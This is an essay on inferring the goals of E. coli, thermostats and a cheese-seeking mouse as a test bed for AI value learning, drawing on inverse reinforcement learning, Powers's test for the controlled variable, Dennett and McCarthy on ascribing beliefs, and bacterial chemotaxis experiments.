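# Inferring the goals of bacteria, thermostats and simple programs as a test for value learning

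## Why ask what a bacterium wants

Value learning is the attempt to have an AI system work out what people want by looking at what they choose, what they say and how their brains work. It is one approach to AI alignment, the problem of getting AI systems to pursue what humans value. Researchers can try the same kind of inference on much simpler systems, such as a thermostat, a bacterium or a program a few lines long. They can take these systems apart and rerun them, and in some cases check the inferred goal against one that somebody wrote down beforehand.

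In *The E-Coli Test for AI Alignment* (2018), alignment researcher John Wentworth poses a challenge. The reader picks any method for aligning an AI with human values and tries to use it to satisfy the values of four or five particular *E. coli* cells (a common gut bacterium) under a microscope. The reader plays the AI and has as much computing power and as many other resources as the task needs.

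Wentworth rejects the obvious answer that the cells want to reproduce as fast as possible, because evolution selected for reproduction and a cell need not pursue what evolution selected for. Selection left the cell with fixed responses that led to offspring in its ancestors' environments. He calls these "frozen-in values", and an AI serving the cell would have to serve them even in a new environment where they no longer lead to offspring. Such responses track a proxy, something that usually, but not always, goes with what selection favoured.

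Wentworth's word for the result, "godshatter", comes from Eliezer Yudkowsky's essay *Thou Art Godshatter* (2007), which makes the argument about humans. Nobody before the twentieth century had an explicit concept of genetic fitness, and people who have the concept still use contraception and eat sweets. A page on the community site LessWrong, *adaptation executors*, gives the everyday example that people who eat too many calories and too few micronutrients do not start to find lettuce delicious. The parallel with humans is the best support for Wentworth's rejection. Hardly anyone would want a powerful AI to maximise the number of human descendants because evolution selected humans for having them, and the inference is no better for bacteria.

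Another answer is that the cells have no consistent values and only run a few hard-coded routines. Wentworth replies that humans have no consistent values either, so an alignment method needs to handle inconsistency. To the complaint that bacteria are too simple to reflect, he replies that people will probably also fail to reflect when it takes too much computation. These replies are weaker, because a person with conflicting preferences still has preferences, while a cell running chemical routines may have none. One commenter under the post suggested that a function returning a system's desires should be undefined for a bacterium. The challenge assumes that the cells have something to satisfy, which needs a separate argument.

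### A complete model of the cell

In *Embedded Agency: Not Just an AI Problem* (2019), Wentworth imagines that biologists have a complete physical model of *E. coli*, including the function of every gene, the speed of every reaction and the physics of every membrane and motor. The model predicts the result of every experiment. Biologists also say that the bacterium takes in information, processes it and makes decisions that roughly maximise fitness in its ancestral environment. If that is right, the model ought to contain a world model (the cell's internal picture of its surroundings) and a utility function (a score for how much the cell prefers each outcome). Wentworth asked which equations someone would solve to extract them. He had no answer, and he asked the same question about financial markets, human brains and trained neural networks.

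A commenter objected that describing a cell as approximately maximising utility was so loose as to mislead. The objection has some force. In the AXRP interview *Natural Abstractions with John Wentworth*, Wentworth observed that biologists talk about *E. coli* in terms of goals and decisions but model it as a plain dynamical system, a set of equations for how quantities change, with the occasional feedback loop. The talk of goals could describe something real in those equations, or it could be a convenient habit.

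Part of the complete model now exists, though for an easier organism. Thornburg, Maytin and colleagues (2026), in *Bringing the genetically minimal cell to life on a computer in 4D*, simulated the full cycle of about 100 minutes in which a bacterium called JCVI-syn3A grows and divides. They had to account for every gene, protein, RNA molecule and chemical reaction in the cell, according to the University of Illinois' *Team simulates a living cell that grows and divides* (2026). But JCVI-syn3A has a genome stripped to the minimum, and the simulation leaves out how a cell senses its surroundings, which is the first place to look for anything like wanting. Models of *E. coli* are less complete. The model from Markus Covert's laboratory at Stanford covers a little over 43% of the characterised genes, by the count in *The Race for the Digital Twin* (2025), an overview on a personal blog. Even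 a finished simulation would not answer Wentworth's question, because it would show where the molecules are and what they do next, and someone would still have to say which part of that is a preference.

In *Theory of Ideal Agents, or of Existing Agents?* (2019), Wentworth distinguishes designing an ideal agent from describing agents that already exist, and treats human values as part of the second problem. He argues that to point an AI at human values, researchers need a theory of how things made of atoms can "want" anything. A bacterium raises the same question but has far fewer parts than a brain, so it is a natural place to start.

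Studying existing systems can also expose errors in the theory. Wentworth's example in the interview is the financial market. Coherence theorems imply, roughly, that a system nobody can drain of money through a series of trades must behave as if it maximised a utility function. Markets are very hard to drain, yet in general they have no such function, because the trades a market will accept depend on how wealth moved among the traders beforehand. Wentworth concluded that the theorems tacitly assume that such history has no effect. A theory of goals tested only on idealised agents may contain other assumptions like this.

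Lessons from cells may still not carry over to people, who can answer questions about what they want, as commenters pointed out at once. The programme also has not produced the missing equations. Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* mainly addresses the preliminary question of which summaries of a physical system, like the energy of a gas, any observer would find natural. He describes the next step as wide open.

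### A mouse and a piece of cheese

The vocabulary for inferring goals comes from machine learning and economics. A small example from *Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024) is enough to introduce it. A mouse stands in the middle of a grid, with cheese equally likely to be on its left or its right. The mouse observes where the cheese is, then goes left or right.

The mouse's *policy* is the rule that gives its action, or the probability of each action, in every situation. For example, the mouse might go toward the cheese with probability 0.8, whichever side the cheese is on. A *reward function* scores states or actions, and the modeller treats the agent as seeking a high total score over time. A *utility function* scores outcomes by how much the agent prefers them. When the mouse makes only one move, the two are equivalent, for example +1 for getting the cheese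 and −1 for missing it. Rawat and Rust (2026) use the two terms interchangeably in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a survey of methods from economics and computer science. Describing the mouse as a cheese-seeker is *goal attribution*, and it does not imply that the mouse represents the goal in its head.

Reinforcement learning starts from a reward function and trains an agent to score well on it. *Inverse reinforcement learning* (IRL) starts from a policy or observed behaviour and looks for a reward function that accounts for it. Inferring a reward function helps predict behaviour in new situations. If a program has inferred that a mouse choosing between two exits likes cheese, it can predict what the mouse will do when a third exit opens with cheese behind it. A program that only copies the mouse has no basis for that prediction. The largest real-world application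 known to Rawat and Rust inferred travellers' route preferences from 110 million Google Maps trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16 to 24%.

Going from behaviour to reward takes an assumption about how a goal produces action. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (2025) uses the term "model of behavior" for this link, which an IRL method has to invert; "behaviour model" is the same thing. One candidate is perfect choice. A more forgiving one, common in the field, is the softmax or Boltzmann rule:

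P(action) is proportional to exp(β × value of the action)

In a task with many steps, the value of an action includes the reward the agent can expect later on. The number β, the *rationality parameter*, measures how reliably the agent picks better actions. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) lets it run from zero upward. At zero the agent chooses at random, and as β grows the best action crowds out the rest. (Notation varies. Rawat and Rust use β for the discount on future rewards, which is unrelated.)

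For the mouse, going toward the cheese has value +1 and going away has value −1, so

P(toward) = exp(β) / (exp(β) + exp(−β)).

If β is the natural logarithm of 2, about 0.69, then exp(β) is 2, exp(−β) is 0.5, and the probability is 2 / 2.5 = 0.8, which matches the policy above. If β were 2, the mouse would get the cheese about 98% of the time.

An observer trying to infer the mouse's values from its choices sees it succeed 80% of the time, which is odds of 4 to 1. Under the softmax rule, the logarithm of those odds, about 1.39, equals β times the difference in value between the two actions. The observer can infer only this product, not β or the difference separately. A difference of 2 with β at 0.69 fits the observations, and so does a difference of 4 with β at 0.35. In the second case, the mouse cares twice as much, but its choices are half as sensitive to value. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning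 with Just Classification and a Few Regressions* (2025) makes the general point that choices determine reward only relative to the amount of noise in the choosing.

Changing the behaviour model distorts the inferred reward more than rescaling does. Suppose the observer assumes that the mouse chooses perfectly, but it goes the wrong way one time in five. The only rewards that fit make the mouse indifferent to cheese, because a perfect chooser that preferred having the cheese would never turn away. Rawat and Rust describe how economists avoid this conclusion by assuming that the agent sees things the observer does not. For example, the mouse might see a cat one time in five, in which case it likes cheese and is not making a mistake when it turns away.

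### Three questions about a goal

It is easy to run together whether a system has a goal, which goal it has, and whether any evidence could settle the matter.

MacDermott and colleagues propose a measure of whether a system has a goal at all, in the spirit of the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which is predicting a system by treating it as a rational agent. They ask how much better the hypothesis "it is after the cheese" predicts the mouse than a coin flip does. With β fitted to the mouse that gets the cheese 80% of the time, the softmax rule gives the mouse's actual moves an average log probability of −0.50, compared with −0.69 for a coin flip. The difference, 0.19, is the mouse's goal-directedness toward cheese. A mouse that always gets the cheese scores the maximum of 0.69. Doubling the utilities doesn't change the score, because the fitted β halves. A mouse that always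 flees the cheese also scores 0.69, because the measure shows that cheese matters to the behaviour but not whether the mouse seeks or avoids it, which has to be determined separately.

Work on IRL mostly assumes that there is a goal and tries to identify it. *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* (Rajcic and Søgaard, 2025) shows how many candidates there can be, even for a mouse seeking cheese. The mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, perhaps even cream cheese, food in general, or an end to hunger. With the slide of *E. coli*, it is also unclear whose goal to infer, since, as one of Wentworth's commenters noted, each cell's values may differ from the population's.

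Another question is whether the goal is *identifiable*, meaning that the available evidence could in principle single it out from its rivals. A goal may not be identifiable even when the system plainly has one. Rajcic and Søgaard imagine the mouse in a maze with no cheese, where searching for cheese and wandering at random look the same. A score of zero there could mean that the mouse has no interest in cheese or that it had no chance to show any. Rawat and Rust consider it a basic problem in their field that many reward functions can explain the same behaviour.

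Rajcic and Søgaard go further and conclude that goal-directedness has no objective measure, only a degree of fit between a system and somebody's formal model of it. Their examples do show that the answer depends on which goals and variables the modeller includes. Once those are fixed, though, everyone who does the calculation gets the same 0.19. The amount of choice left to the modeller may well differ between a mouse, a cell and a program.

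### Four kinds of evidence

The mouse's 80% record is evidence from *behaviour*, meaning what a system does when left alone. This kind of evidence is the easiest to collect and is the usual input to inverse reinforcement learning (IRL).

Evidence from *intervention* comes from changing the world and watching whether the policy changes with it. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) uses this idea to define agents as systems that would adapt their policy if their actions influenced the world differently. In the paper's example, a mouse stands on ice in the middle of three squares. It moves in the direction it aims with probability 0.75 and slips the opposite way otherwise, and the cheese is on the right with probability 0.9. Aiming right gets the cheese 70% of the time (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1) and aiming left 30%, so a cheese-seeker aims right, but so does a mouse that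 turns right out of habit. If the experimenter then moves the cheese so that it is usually on the left, and gives the mouse enough trials to find out, only the cheese-seeker will switch to aiming left.

A different change tests the rival explanation that the mouse simply heads toward the smell. Suppose the cheese stays on the right, but the ice gets so slippery that the mouse usually lands on the side it did not aim for. A mouse that wants to get the cheese should learn to aim left, while one that simply heads toward the smell will keep aiming right.

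Researchers get evidence from *internal mechanism* by examining how a system works inside. In the discussion under his 2019 post, Wentworth objects that IRL treats the agent as a black box. He argues that by looking inside, researchers can work out what the system would do in situations that never arise, and can test a hypothesis such as "it prefers to travel in circles" by examining the computation itself.

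We would still need a way to infer preferences from the parts. One commenter on the 2018 challenge proposed a procedure for *E. coli*. It would isolate each of the cell's one to four thousand kinds of protein, list what each does inside the cell, keep the effects that ten or more proteins produce, and count those with many causes and few further effects as final goals. But nearly everything a cell does gives off heat, so waste heat might qualify as a final goal. A rule for inferring goals from a mechanism is an assumption that needs defending, just as a model of behaviour is.

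Evidence from *history* concerns how the system came to be: what a designer intended, what a training process rewarded, or what natural selection favoured. Kenton and colleagues found that they needed this kind of evidence. By their definition, a policy trained by reinforcement learning and then frozen is generally not an agent, because it will not adapt when its actions start to have different effects. The policy together with its training process does count as an agent, because training under the new conditions would have produced a different policy. For *E. coli* the corresponding process is natural selection, and including it brings back reproduction as the goal, which Wentworth rejected.

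## The thermostat

A room thermostat has a sensor, a dial and a switch that controls a heater. In an old mechanical model, the sensor is a strip of two metals bonded together. One metal expands more than the other as it warms, so the strip bends. When it bends far enough, it opens an electrical contact and the heater stops. As the strip cools, it straightens, the contact closes and the heater starts again. The owner chooses a temperature, called the *set point*, by turning the dial, which changes how far the strip must bend to open the contact.

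*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* (McCarthy, 1979) describes a simple thermostat that, when set to 20 °C, turns the heat on at 19 °C, turns it off at 21 °C, and leaves it unchanged in between. Anyone can learn the whole mechanism in a few minutes and still not know what the thermostat's goal is. It might be to keep the room at 20 °C, to keep the sensor at 20 °C, to keep the metal strip inside the thermostat bent by a certain amount, or to keep the owner comfortable.

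### Purpose as feedback

An early account treats purpose as the correction of errors. Rosenblueth, Wiener and Bigelow (1943) called behaviour purposeful if an observer may interpret it as directed to a goal, a definition they admitted was vague. Their paper, *Behavior, Purpose and Teleology*, helped found cybernetics, the study of control in animals and machines. Their examples are more helpful than the definition. A clock's designer had a purpose, but the clock's movement doesn't head towards any final condition. A gun can hit a target, but someone can just as well fire it at random. A target-seeking torpedo is different because seeking the target is part of how it works. It has *negative feedback*, meaning that its remaining error controls what it does next in a way that reduces the error.

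The paper does not mention thermostats, but a thermostat has the same kind of loop. When the room is at 18 °C, two degrees below the set point, the boiler runs and the gap shrinks. The thermostat fits less well with the 1943 scheme's requirement that purposeful behaviour be *active*, meaning that the object itself supplies the energy of its output. The unit on the wall only controls the boiler's energy, so by this definition it is passive and has no purpose. If the boiler and its fuel count as part of the system, the behaviour becomes active and purposeful.

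Rosenblueth and colleagues also wrote that "signals from the goal" must direct the behaviour at some point. The philosophers Richard Taylor and Israel Scheffler objected that a goal may be absent or unreachable. Someone who searches the house for keys that are at the bottom of a lake has a purpose, although the keys send no signals. A thermostat set to 20 °C raises the same difficulty. If the boiler breaks down and the room cools to 9 °C, the thermostat keeps calling for heat, although there is no room at 20 °C to send a signal.

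This defeats the 1943 wording, but feedback does not need a goal that already exists in the world. *Quantitative Analysis of Purposive Systems* (Powers, 1978) locates the goal inside the system. William Powers was a control theorist who wanted to rebuild psychology around feedback. In his account, a control system compares an incoming signal with a *reference signal* and acts to make the two match, and in a living thing "purpose" is another name for the reference signal. The thermostat's reference is the position of its dial, which stays the same whether or not the boiler works. That position becomes a goal about rooms or temperatures only when someone specifies what the incoming signal measures.

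### Three beliefs and a goal

In *True Believers*, Dennett (1981) describes three ways to predict what a system will do. The *physical stance* uses the system's material and the laws of physics to calculate, for example, how far the strip bends at 21 °C. The *design stance* assumes that the system works as its designer intended, so the heat will go off above the set point. That assumption fails in conditions far from those the designer planned for, as in Dennett's example of an alarm clock full of liquid helium. Under the *intentional stance*, the predictor treats the system as a rational agent, works out what it ought to believe and want given its situation and purpose, and expects it to act accordingly. The predictor therefore expects the thermostat to turn off the boiler once it believes that the room has reached the temperature it wants.

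The intentional stance seems to work on almost anything. Dennett imagines that the lectern he is speaking from believes it stands at the centre of the civilised world and wants to stay there, which correctly predicts that it won't move. He rejects the attribution because everybody already knew that the lectern would do nothing and chose its beliefs and desires to fit. A thermostat is a somewhat better candidate because it does different things in different conditions, so a prediction about it can fail. But an engineer who understands its bimetallic strip and switch gains nothing from attributing beliefs to it.

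Dennett does not want a system's beliefs to depend on how much engineering the observer knows. He argues that adopting the intentional stance is optional, but its success or failure is an objective fact. Martians who could predict every particle on Wall Street would still miss something, he says, if they did not see that countless different finger movements can place the same order for 500 shares of General Motors. McCarthy makes a similar point about thermostats, which measure and represent temperature in many ways. The beliefs he ascribes to them vary less than their mechanisms do.

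*Ascribing Mental Qualities to Machines* ascribes to a simple thermostat exactly three beliefs, that the room is too cold, too hot or OK, and one goal, that the room should be OK. McCarthy considers an ascription legitimate when it conveys the same information about a machine as it would about a person. He prefers to ascribe the fewest beliefs that account for the behaviour, which means none for stones and would also mean none for Dennett's lectern. Complexity alone does not justify ascribing beliefs to a machine. McCarthy finds it hard to ascribe beliefs or goals to cars, even though they are more complex than thermostats.

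McCarthy concedes that ascribing beliefs to a single thermostat has only a modest benefit, but he found it more useful when his house overheated upstairs. He asked whether the upstairs thermostat mistakenly believed that it was too cold there, or whether the furnace thermostat mistakenly believed that the water was too cold. Neither was mistaken; a controller had tried to shut off the hot water but couldn't because a valve was stuck. Describing the system in terms of beliefs and attempts separated the possible faults in a way that is useful for repair. For the same reason, McCarthy would still say that a thermostat knows the room is cold after someone has cut its wires to the furnace.

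The philosopher John Searle thought this was absurd. In a passage from his book *Minds, Brains, and Science*, reproduced in Futility Closet's *Hot Air* (2024), he recalls asking McCarthy what beliefs his thermostat had. McCarthy named the same three beliefs, and Searle presents this answer as his favourite exaggerated claim on behalf of computers. Searle argues against such claims with the Chinese room, a thought experiment in which a person follows a rule book for manipulating Chinese characters. The person could give convincing answers without understanding any Chinese, so Searle concludes that running the right program is not enough for understanding.

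McCarthy does not claim that the thermostat understands anything. He writes that "too cold" is a phrase in our language and that the device need not have the concept. Searle is right that this is much less than people normally mean by a belief. The difference matters a great deal to anyone who thinks that a thermostat's wants deserve to be satisfied, but less for goal attribution, which doesn't require understanding.

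*Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* proposes a stricter condition for attributing goals than predictive success. The attribution must unify facts that would otherwise have nothing in common. An animal seeks food in many ways, in response to many sensory inputs, and no single chemical explanation covers just those behaviours. Saying that the animal wants food unifies them. A bare thermostat fails this condition because the bending of one strip explains everything it does.

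### What the beliefs are about

McCarthy and Dennett credit the thermostat with different beliefs, though all their descriptions fit the same switch. Dennett playfully allows it about half a dozen, including that the boiler is on or off, while McCarthy says it has no opinion about whether the heat is on. McCarthy also mentions an alternative to his own list, with one belief about what the temperature is and another about what it should be, and says it is unclear which is better.

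Dennett then argues that even half a dozen beliefs about rooms and boilers are too many. The same control mechanism could regulate the water in a tank or the speed of a train if it were connected to a different sensor and output. It can be said to believe only that some A is too F or too G, and that doing K would make A more F. That belief is about a particular boiler only because someone connected the mechanism to it.

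Dennett next imagines giving the device an eye that can recognise shivering people, an ear so that people can tell it how cold they are, and enough geography to infer that Winnipeg in December is probably cold. It also chooses its fuel, buys from the cheapest reliable dealer and checks the weather stripping. Each addition makes the device harder to reuse for trains or water tanks. Fewer interpretations fit its internal states, until in practice, though never in principle, only one is left. Dennett concludes that such a device has beliefs about heat and about the particular room it is in, because nobody can imagine another setting in which it would work.

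In a note, he credits McCarthy with an analogy to ciphers, in which a very short message may have two unrelated solutions but a long one almost never does. The thermostat is like the short message, in that radically different ascriptions may fit it equally well. McCarthy expected this to be rare in systems of practical interest, since otherwise we would notice ambiguities in people we know that we could not resolve.

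If this is right, it is good news for inferring human values, because a thermostat's ambiguity would come partly from its simplicity. But Dennett's argument is mainly about what the device's states refer to, and a device can have unambiguous beliefs about heat while its goals remain unclear. The additions that rule out trains and water tanks also introduce new candidate goals. The improved thermostat's goals might include keeping the room at 20 °C, preventing people from shivering, or keeping the fuel bill low, and an observer would have to learn how it trades these off. Dennett accepts that two rival interpretations of a person could be about equally good, with no further fact to decide between them, though he thinks radical cases hardly arise in practice. He also argues that the principles for interpreting a thermostat and a person are the same, but that we learn very little about how a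 person works inside from knowing how a thermostat does.

### The test for the controlled variable

Powers offers a way to choose between candidate goals by experiment. The experiment identifies the *controlled variable*, which is the quantity that a feedback system keeps near a set value despite disturbances. The experimenter picks a candidate quantity and works out how much a disturbance would change it if the system did nothing. The experimenter then applies the disturbance and measures the change. If the quantity moves as much as predicted, the system is not controlling it. If it barely moves, something is cancelling the disturbance, and the experimenter has to check that the system is responsible and that it senses the quantity.

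In Powers (1979), in *The Nature of Robots*, the system is a person with a control handle in front of a screen. Three cursors drift from side to side, each with its own hidden disturbance. The handle moves all three, and the person chooses one to hold still. For one of the cursors,

cursor position = disturbance + handle position.

If the person holds that cursor at zero, the handle position must equal the disturbance with its sign reversed. An observer can tell which cursor the person chose by checking which cursor's disturbance the handle cancels. Practised subjects cancelled the disturbance almost perfectly. The correlation between the handle and the chosen cursor's disturbance was typically 0.995 in magnitude, while the correlation between the handle and the cursor was about 0.1.

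Those figures show how inferring goals from behaviour alone can mislead. An ordinary statistical analysis would link the person's actions to the disturbance, which the person could not see, and find little connection to the cursor, the only thing the person cared about. This is because good control keeps the controlled variable almost constant, which leaves little variation for anything to correlate with.

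Suppose a thermostat keeps a house at 20 °C, and the house loses heat in proportion to the difference between the indoor and outdoor temperatures. When the outdoor temperature drops from 10 °C to 0 °C, the house loses heat twice as fast, so the boiler has to run twice as much. In the records, the boiler's running time will change with the outdoor temperature, which the thermostat cannot sense, while the indoor temperature will hardly change. Someone with only those records could easily conclude that the thermostat's goal involves the weather.

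The test corrects this mistake. If the boiler had kept its earlier output, the room would have cooled from 20 °C to 10 °C. It stayed within about a degree of 20 °C, so something cancelled nearly the whole disturbance. Thick stone walls can also keep a room's temperature steady for a while, so the experimenter has to trace the cancellation to the boiler. The disturbance also has to be mild enough for the boiler to offset, because otherwise the temperature would fall and a working thermostat would seem to control nothing.

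### A lamp beside the sensor

The cold weather supports the hypothesis that the thermostat controls the temperature of the room, but it doesn't show whether the thermostat controls the room's temperature or only the sensor's, because the two changed together. In the following example, which uses invented numbers, they differ because someone puts a lamp next to the thermostat. The lamp keeps the sensor 4 °C warmer than the rest of the room and barely warms the room itself. The table leaves out the small temperature swings as the boiler turns on and off.

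| | Sensor | Room | Boiler |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the lamp | 20 °C | 20 °C | on and off as needed |
| Just after the lamp goes on | 24 °C | 20 °C | off |
| Some hours later | 20 °C | 16 °C | on and off as needed |

If the boiler had carried on as before, the sensor would have stayed at 24 °C and the room at 20 °C. The thermostat lowered both by 4 °C, which brought the sensor back to 20 °C but cooled the room to 16 °C. So the device controls the temperature of its sensor, and it controls the temperature of the room only when the two are the same.

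Powers generalises this to the claim that control systems control what they sense. He adds that a control system is useful to its owner only if its input depends strictly on the thing the owner wants controlled, so the input must be shielded from everything else. The lamp heats the sensor despite the shielding. In ordinary conditions the sensor's temperature is a good proxy for the room's, and nobody has any reason to distinguish them, but an AI that set out to serve the thermostat would need to. It should move the lamp if the goal is a warm room, but if the goal is a warm sensor, it could leave the lamp there, adjust the brightness and let the house freeze.

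The lamp still does not show whether the thermostat controls the temperature of the sensor or the bend of the strip, because heat changes both. To tell them apart, suppose somebody presses on the strip with a pencil, bending it as much as 3 °C of extra warmth would. The heat goes off until the strip has cooled by 3 °C and returned to its usual bend. The sensor is now at 17 °C, so the thermostat was controlling the bend. Marken, in *The Study of Living Control Systems*, notes that a controlled variable typically depends on several physical variables, as Romeo's distance from Juliet depends on where each of them is. The bend of the strip depends on its temperature and on anything that presses against it.

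With each new disturbance, the inferred goal has referred to something further inside the device and become less like anything people would recognise as a goal. "Keep the strip bent this much" is the most accurate description so far, but it is also close to a plain description of the mechanism. If nobody touches the strip, it predicts nothing more than "keep the sensor at 20 °C" does.

The thermostat alone does not control the owner's comfort, because it does nothing if the owner comes down with a chill and shivers at 20 °C. The owner and the thermostat together may well control it, because an owner who feels cold turns up the dial. For example, with the lamp still on, setting the dial to 24 °C brings the room back to 20 °C. But the claim that the thermostat is *for* the owner's comfort is about why it is on the wall, and disturbing the temperature cannot confirm or refute that.

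### A heater that cools

Powers's test disturbs a quantity without changing the machinery. Kenton and colleagues change the machinery instead, because their definition of an agent depends on whether its policy would adapt. They imagine altering a heater so that it cools the room. The installed thermostat does not adapt. It turns the heater on when the room is too cold and keeps it on as the room gets colder, so by their definition it is not an agent. However, if its designers had known about the altered heater, they would probably have built a different thermostat, so the thermostat together with its design process does count as an agent.

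The definition is strict in order to exclude lucky accidents. A rock may happen to be the right size to block a pipe, but it would not have been a different size if the pipe had been wider. A thermostat is more adaptable than the rock because it adjusts to an open window or a cold night, but it does not respond to a change in what its own switch does.

After the trouble with the valve, McCarthy wanted a heating system that would detect whether its actions had succeeded and adapt to failures. A controller with one extra rule, which reverses the switch if calling for heat makes the room colder, would cope with the altered heater without help from its designers. Those few lines of code would turn a non-agent into an agent, at least for this one change, but most people would not think the thermostat had acquired a new goal.

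Including the designers also lets us ask whether the goal is the owner's comfort. Kenton and colleagues test whether an agent values something for its own sake by cutting off that thing's further effects and seeing whether the agent still adapts its policy to changes in it. If everyone wore heated clothing, for example, the temperature of a room would no longer affect anyone's comfort. If the designers would then stop caring whether heaters heat or cool, they valued a warm room only as a means to comfort. But the designers may value comfort only because comfortable customers buy thermostats. The test could then identify the manufacturer's income as the goal, which is a strange goal to attribute to a thermostat.

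These answers may be true of the people who made the thermostat, and somebody could check by asking them.

### Choosing a frame

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025) also use the thermostat as an example, and conclude that we can only say whether it is an agent after choosing a reference frame. On their account, an agent must have a boundary, be the source of its own actions, have a goal, and adapt its outputs to its inputs in pursuit of that goal. They argue that checking each of these four conditions requires a prior choice, and they call the set of these choices the frame. Their argument is philosophical, and they leave a formal definition of a frame and a proof for later work.

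The *boundary* of the system can include only the wall unit, the unit and the boiler, or the unit, the boiler and the owner. This choice has already affected whether the thermostat counts as active in the 1943 scheme and whether the system controls comfort.

The *source of action* depends on which causes the modeller includes. In a model with the air, the metal strip and the contact, warm air pushes the strip much as a wrecking ball pushes a wall, whereas in a model with only a temperature reading and a command to the boiler, the command starts in the thermostat. Abel and colleagues point out that Kenton and colleagues describe their own method as relative to the choice of variables.

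Abel and colleagues observe that one can also say a broken thermostat whose output always sets the room to 20 °C has the goal of setting it to 20 °C. An observer needs some further principle to call the working thermostat's goal meaningful and the broken one's meaningless.

Whether the thermostat shows *adaptation* depends on whether a change in behaviour means a change in its output or in the rule that produces the output. The output changes when the room cools, but the rule never changes. Powers's test and the definition by Kenton and colleagues differ on this point, so the thermostat can pass one and fail the other even if everyone agrees about how it works.

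Abel and colleagues are right that these choices come first, and the thermostat shows that the choices can reverse the verdict. But Abel and colleagues go too far in calling them arbitrary. Powers's test separates the working thermostat from the broken one, because only the working one changes its output when somebody opens a window. Using that test is also a choice, but there is a reason for it, since the test identifies the device that will keep a house warm through the winter. A frame can also lead to false predictions. Someone who takes the goal to be a room at 20 °C will expect the room to stay at 20 °C when the lamp goes on, and will be wrong by four degrees.

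Abel and colleagues suggest selecting frames by how well they predict or explain, which would turn Dennett's intentional stance into a formal principle. One way to do this is a Bayesian comparison of agent and device descriptions. Prediction rules out the room's temperature as the thermostat's goal, but it can't distinguish between the sensor's temperature and the bend of the strip until someone intervenes, for example by pushing the strip with a pencil.

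## E. coli in a chemical gradient and a roundworm in a temperature gradient

*E. coli* swims by rotating several long filaments called flagella, each with a motor at its base. When all the motors turn counterclockwise, the flagella form a bundle and push the cell forward in a fairly straight line, called a *run*. When motors switch to clockwise, the bundle comes apart and the cell *tumbles*, which leaves it pointing in a roughly random new direction. If cells tumbled at a constant rate, they would only spread out. They move towards better conditions because their runs last longer when conditions are improving. Biologists call this *chemotaxis*, and they call the chemicals that cells swim towards *attractants*.

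The cell has to compare concentrations of the attractant over time, and it does not work out which way the attractant lies. *Is E. coli good at chemotaxis?* (Endres, 2026) explains that the cell is so small that random jostling turns it round before it could measure a difference in concentration between its two ends.

*Multiple functions of flagellar motility and chemotaxis in bacterial physiology* (Colin, Ni and colleagues, 2021) describes the machinery that controls tumbling. Clusters of receptors sit in the cell's membrane together with an enzyme, CheA, which attaches phosphate to a small protein, CheY. With phosphate attached, CheY drifts to the motors and makes them turn clockwise, so the cell tumbles. Another enzyme, CheZ, continually removes the phosphate, so the signal at the motors follows CheA's activity with only a short delay. When an attractant binds to a receptor, CheA becomes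 less active, less CheY carries phosphate, and the current run lasts longer.

With only these parts, the cell would respond to the level of attractant and not to changes in it. Two slower enzymes give it a memory. CheR adds methyl groups to the receptors, which raises CheA's activity, and CheB removes them. According to the review *Bacterial chemotaxis* (2015), CheR acts only on inactive receptors and CheB only on active ones, so after any disturbance the two enzymes bring the activity back towards its usual level over a few seconds. Because of this delay, the methyl groups reflect the concentration a few seconds ago, and the receptors' activity reflects how the current concentration differs from that.

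Roughly, the cell subtracts its average reading over the previous three seconds from its average over the latest second. The midpoints of those periods are two seconds apart, so if the concentration rises by 1% per second as the cell swims, the difference is about 2%, and the run lengthens. At any constant concentration, the difference is zero. The cell responds to relative changes, so a rise from 10 to 11 units has about the same effect as a rise from 100 to 110.

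### From the receptor to the descendants

Each stage from receptor activity to reproduction suggests a possible goal. The cell might be trying to make its receptors less active, to reach a high concentration of attractant, to take up nutrients, to grow, or to leave descendants. In the gut these outcomes usually occur together, just as the temperatures of the sensor and the room rose and fell together until somebody put a lamp beside the thermostat.

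Powers's test for the controlled variable identifies receptor activity as a quantity that E. coli controls, though not by swimming. If an experimenter adds the amino acid aspartate to the water, receptor activity drops, then returns almost exactly to its earlier level. The enzymes CheR and CheB restore it, and they would do the same in a cell that could not swim. Swimming up a gradient works against them, because it keeps exposing the receptors to more attractant. Swimming therefore serves a different quantity from the one the cell holds steady, and it has no set point of its own.

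The next candidate, attractant concentration, could mean two different things. Sennesh and Ramstead (2025), in *An Affective-Taxis Hypothesis for Alignment and Interpretability*, propose modelling navigation of this kind with a reward equal to the rate at which the logarithm of the concentration rises as the animal moves. Over a whole journey these rewards add up to

log(final concentration) − log(starting concentration),

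so time spent at the top earns nothing. A reward for uptake would instead count the concentration at every moment, and staying at the top would be worth a great deal. Both rewards favour climbing, but they would give different instructions to an AI trying to satisfy the cells in Wentworth's challenge. For uptake, it could put them in a rich broth and leave them there. To keep the first reward coming at 1% per second, it would have to double the concentration about every 70 seconds, and after an hour the concentration would be more than a thousand trillion times higher.

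### Adler's experiments

In 1969 the biologist Julius Adler published experiments that separated the attractants from the food. Egbert, Barandiaran and Di Paolo (2010), in *A Minimal Model of Metabolism-Based Chemotaxis*, list five findings:

- Some chemicals that *E. coli* metabolises extensively do not attract it.
- Some chemicals that it cannot metabolise do attract it.
- Chemicals attract the cells even when another chemical that they can metabolise is present.
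- Attractants with similar structures compete with each other, but not with structurally unrelated ones.
- Some mutants no longer swim towards certain attractants, although they can still metabolise them.

Adler concluded that extensive metabolism of an attractant is neither required nor sufficient for chemotaxis.

The second finding is the strongest evidence against nutrient uptake as the goal of the swimming. Like the lamp beside the thermostat, an attractant that the cell cannot metabolise separates the signal from what it usually indicates, and the cells follow the signal. The finding also counts against growth and descendants as goals, since such a chemical contributes to neither. The third finding counts against a kind of hunger, in which a cell with enough food would stop looking for more.

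The mutants are weaker evidence than they seem, because they may have lost a sense and kept the goal, just as a person who loses their sight may walk past a meal they still want. The competition between similar chemicals is more informative. It suggests that these chemicals share a receptor, and that an attractant matters to the cell only through its effect on that receptor. This favours the first candidate, receptor activity, over the concentration of any chemical as such.

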